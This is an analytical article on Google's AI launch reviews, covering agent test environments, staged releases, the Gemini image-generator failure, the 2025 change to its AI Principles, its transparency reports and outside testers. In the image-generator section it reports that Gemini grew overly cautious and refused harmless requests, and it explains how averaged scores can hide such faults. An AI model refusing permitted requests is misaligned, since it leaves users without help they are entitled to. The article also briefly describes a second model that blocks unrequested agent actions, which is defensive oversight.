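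Newer products have also required different tests. Unlike a chatbot, which can only write bad advice, an AI agent can act on it by buying something or sending a message. Google built a closed imitation of online services where testers can let an agent make mistakes without affecting the public web. For its Chrome agent, Google added a second model that can block actions the user did not ask for, and it requires a person to confirm payments and social media posts.

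### Checks after a launch

Google usually releases a product in stages. Employees try it first, then trusted testers outside the company and a small share of users, before Google adds more countries and languages. People under 18 get access only after further testing. Bard went from employee testing to a public waiting list in five weeks. Google's reports don't specify how long each stage lasts or what result would stop the next one, and how cautious a release is depends on both.

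After a launch, staff read users' feedback and repeat earlier tests to see whether an update has broken anything. They also check whether a fault in one product occurs in others, which is useful when dozens of products share a model. If Bard's successor gave dangerous advice about diving, for example, Google could put the same questions to its search engine's AI features.

### The failure of Gemini's image generator

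The newer arrangement had an early public failure in February 2024, when Google had to stop Gemini from generating pictures of people. In a post quoted by Fox Business, Raghavan explained that the model showed a range of people even where that was plainly wrong, and that it had become too cautious over time, refusing some harmless requests.

The inaccurate pictures probably came from an attempt to fix the kind of bias Google had found in Imagen. Tuning a model to vary the people in its pictures is a reasonable response, but a test that scores only variety will also give high scores to pictures with too much of it.

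An average score can hide this kind of damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers send an image generator 900 general requests, such as "a doctor," and 100 requests about specific historical groups:

| Type of request | Good pictures before tuning | Good pictures after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 900 general requests | 540 (60%) | 855 (95%) |
| 100 historical requests | 95 (95%) | 20 (20%) |
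| All 1,000 | 635 (63.5%) | 875 (87.5%) |

The overall score rises by 24 points, but most of the historical pictures become wrong. Reviewers who saw only the total would approve the change. Someone has to think of historical requests beforehand and report their results separately to catch the problem.

The excessive caution needs a different remedy. If a model grows more cautious over time, an accurate pre-launch test can be out of date a month later. Google has to repeat its tests after each change and count refusals of harmless requests as failures too.

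It is unclear which review should have caught these problems. The impact assessments described in *Gemini* covered text that the models wrote in response to text, pictures and video, so they do not show how Google tested the image feature. The product team tested for "inclusion," but Google did not specify whether those tests covered generated pictures. The former employee told Fox Business that rapid changes of department and poor coordination had probably contributed, and that such problems would persist without outside regulation and a major overhaul. Google disputes this person's account.

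Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before Google would turn the feature back on. Switching it off was a quick and effective response, but the fault was unusually easy to spot, since many people can recognize a picture that gets history wrong, while few would notice a wrong answer about decompression after a dive. Google's fast reaction to the pictures is therefore weak evidence that its monitoring would catch the kind of mistake that worried Bard's reviewers.

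### The AI Principles after February 2025

In February 2025 Google changed the rules that reviewers apply. It replaced the seven objectives with three broad commitments: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It also dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, which had still appeared in full in its report for 2023.

Google kept part of the old list's first ban, the test of whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. It replaced the ban on technologies that contravene international law and human rights with a promise, in its post announcing the new Principles, that its work will "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of both. It did not directly replace the explicit bans on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms.

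Under the old rules, a reviewer who received a proposal for a weapon only had to decide whether its main purpose was to injure people. If it was, the reviewer had to reject it, whatever the benefits. Now the reviewer has to weigh the benefits, which could include national security, against the risks. Google also considers whether a project needs custom development or uses widely available technology, a factor already listed in the seventh of its original objectives.

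Google argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology with many common standards, including those of the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization. It also cited global competition for AI leadership and wrote that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that "supports national security." There is a reasonable case for this, since elected governments have to defend their countries and a flat ban can exclude defensive systems along with aggressive ones.

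However, a ban is much easier for employees to enforce. An employee who objected to a weapon could point to a published sentence, and an executive who wanted to proceed had to explain why it didn't apply. When an objection is based on risks and benefits, an executive can always reply that the benefits are larger, and the executive usually decides. Google made its 2026 Pentagon deal after removing the bans, though the old rules would not necessarily have blocked it.

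The new Principles changed less for chatbots, because reviewers must still ask whether a product's likely benefits substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks. Google told the OECD that the Principles also commit the company to avoiding unfair bias, promoting privacy and security, and respecting intellectual property. Two reviewers who thought a chatbot gave dangerous advice could make much the same argument today as in March 2023.

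### What Google's annual reports disclose

Google has published a report on its AI reviews every year since 2019. The table compares four of them.

| Report | Who decides on a launch | Reviews that year | Products it describes as held back or limited | Who signed or presented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, for 2022 | Reviewers give guidance, and the Advanced Technology Review Council decides the hardest cases | "Hundreds" | Imagen and LaMDA | Marian Croak and Jen Gennai |
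| Google, for 2023 | Senior management oversees reviews, with no body named | More than 500 | Universal Dubbing | Nobody named |
| Google, for 2024 | "Executive reviewers" | Not given | Phased releases only | Laurie Richardson |
| Google, for 2025 | The Launch Review forum for models, and expert reviews and other forums for applications | Not given | Phased releases only | Laurie Richardson and Helen King |

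The latest report makes clear which body approves a new Gemini model, which the report for 2023 did not. It is still vague about who approves applications, because Google mentions several forums without explaining which can stop a product.

After 2023, Google stopped publishing the number of reviews and began publishing the number of red-team exercises instead. The number of reviews was never a good measure of quality, but readers could use it to see whether reviewers' workload was growing faster than the company admitted. The two figures cannot be compared, because a red-team exercise is a test, while a review ends in a judgment about whether and how to launch.

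The loss of published refusals matters more. Google used to explain why it had held back Imagen or rejected a credit-scoring product, which showed outsiders what reviewers considered unacceptable. The main product cases in the last two reports, including the protein model AlphaFold 3, Gemma and Gemini 3, all ended in a release. The process could be thorough: for AlphaFold 3, Google consulted more than 50 outside experts, and a council of senior internal specialists reviewed the assessment. But readers cannot learn from approvals alone what would have led to a refusal.

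Google may have had fewer refusals to report. If reviewers join a project early, they can change a dangerous design before anyone asks for permission to launch it. Google may also have stayed silent because describing an unreleased product would tell rivals what it is working on. It could avoid that problem by publishing only the number of refusals and the type of risk behind each.

The people who present the reports have also changed. In January 2023, one of the two presenters was Gennai, who ran the reviews. Richardson and King (2026) signed *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* as vice presidents, Richardson of Trust and Safety and King of responsibility at Google DeepMind. Both rank above a director, which may help them when they disagree with a product team. Neither the post nor the report makes clear whether either can block a launch.

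### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Model cards are the public's best chance to check a review, because in them Google publishes some of a model's test results and known weaknesses. The card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came late. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote on April 9 that Google had released the model without one, which they considered an apparent violation of promises the company had made to the US government and at international AI safety summits.

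Google published the card about a week later, when the model had already been out for weeks. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome." By July Google had also released a longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, which describes tests by a group outside the development team and the council's role in the release.

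DeepMind's reviewers may have had full test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro when they needed them, even though the public model card came late, since *Imagen 3* describes internal model cards that staff prepare before a launch. But people who used the model in its first weeks could not check this. The delay also makes publication a weaker safeguard, because outside experts cannot warn anyone about gaps in the testing until they can see what the company tested.

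On April 22, days after the criticism, Google told the OECD that it published model cards and technical reports "regularly." That was true, but the dispute was about whether a card should be released with the model. Google did better with Gemini 3, which, according to its 2026 report, launched with a document explaining how it had tested the model for severe risks and why it considered the model safe to release.

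### Oversight by the board and outside testers

The shareholders who asked Alphabet in 2024 to make a board committee responsible for AI were worried about how fast Google was launching products after Bard. They cited a New York Times report that the company was testing AI on at least 21 kinds of personal and professional tasks, including life advice, and a reviewer's complaint that Bard behaved erratically when connected to people's email and documents.

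Alphabet opposed the change, but some of its directors now sit with senior Google managers on Google's AGI Futures Council. Google uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The council makes recommendations on the long-term benefits and dangers of such systems, on technical safety and on international standards.

The shareholders had requested something quite different, a committee with a duty to oversee management. The council advises management and includes some of its members. It also focuses on the long term, and Google lists launch reviews separately, so a director on the council might hear about AI that deceives its users but not about a dispute over an upcoming chatbot launch. Weidinger and colleagues mentioned an earlier AGI Safety Council, which dealt with extreme risks, but it is unclear whether the new council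 replaced it.

Outside testers examine some models before release. For Gemini 3, Google gave early access to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from companies such as Apollo Research. These testers design their own methods, so their tests are harder to satisfy than a company's own. The time they spend on a model varies a lot. Google told the OECD that some groups had worked full time on an earlier model, Gemini 1.5, while others had spent one or two days a week on it.

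The testers report to Google's developers and governance groups, and Google does not say they have the right to delay a launch or publish an objection. Ireland's Data Protection Commission did not test Bard, but it had more influence over the product than the testers did because the commission could enforce a law.
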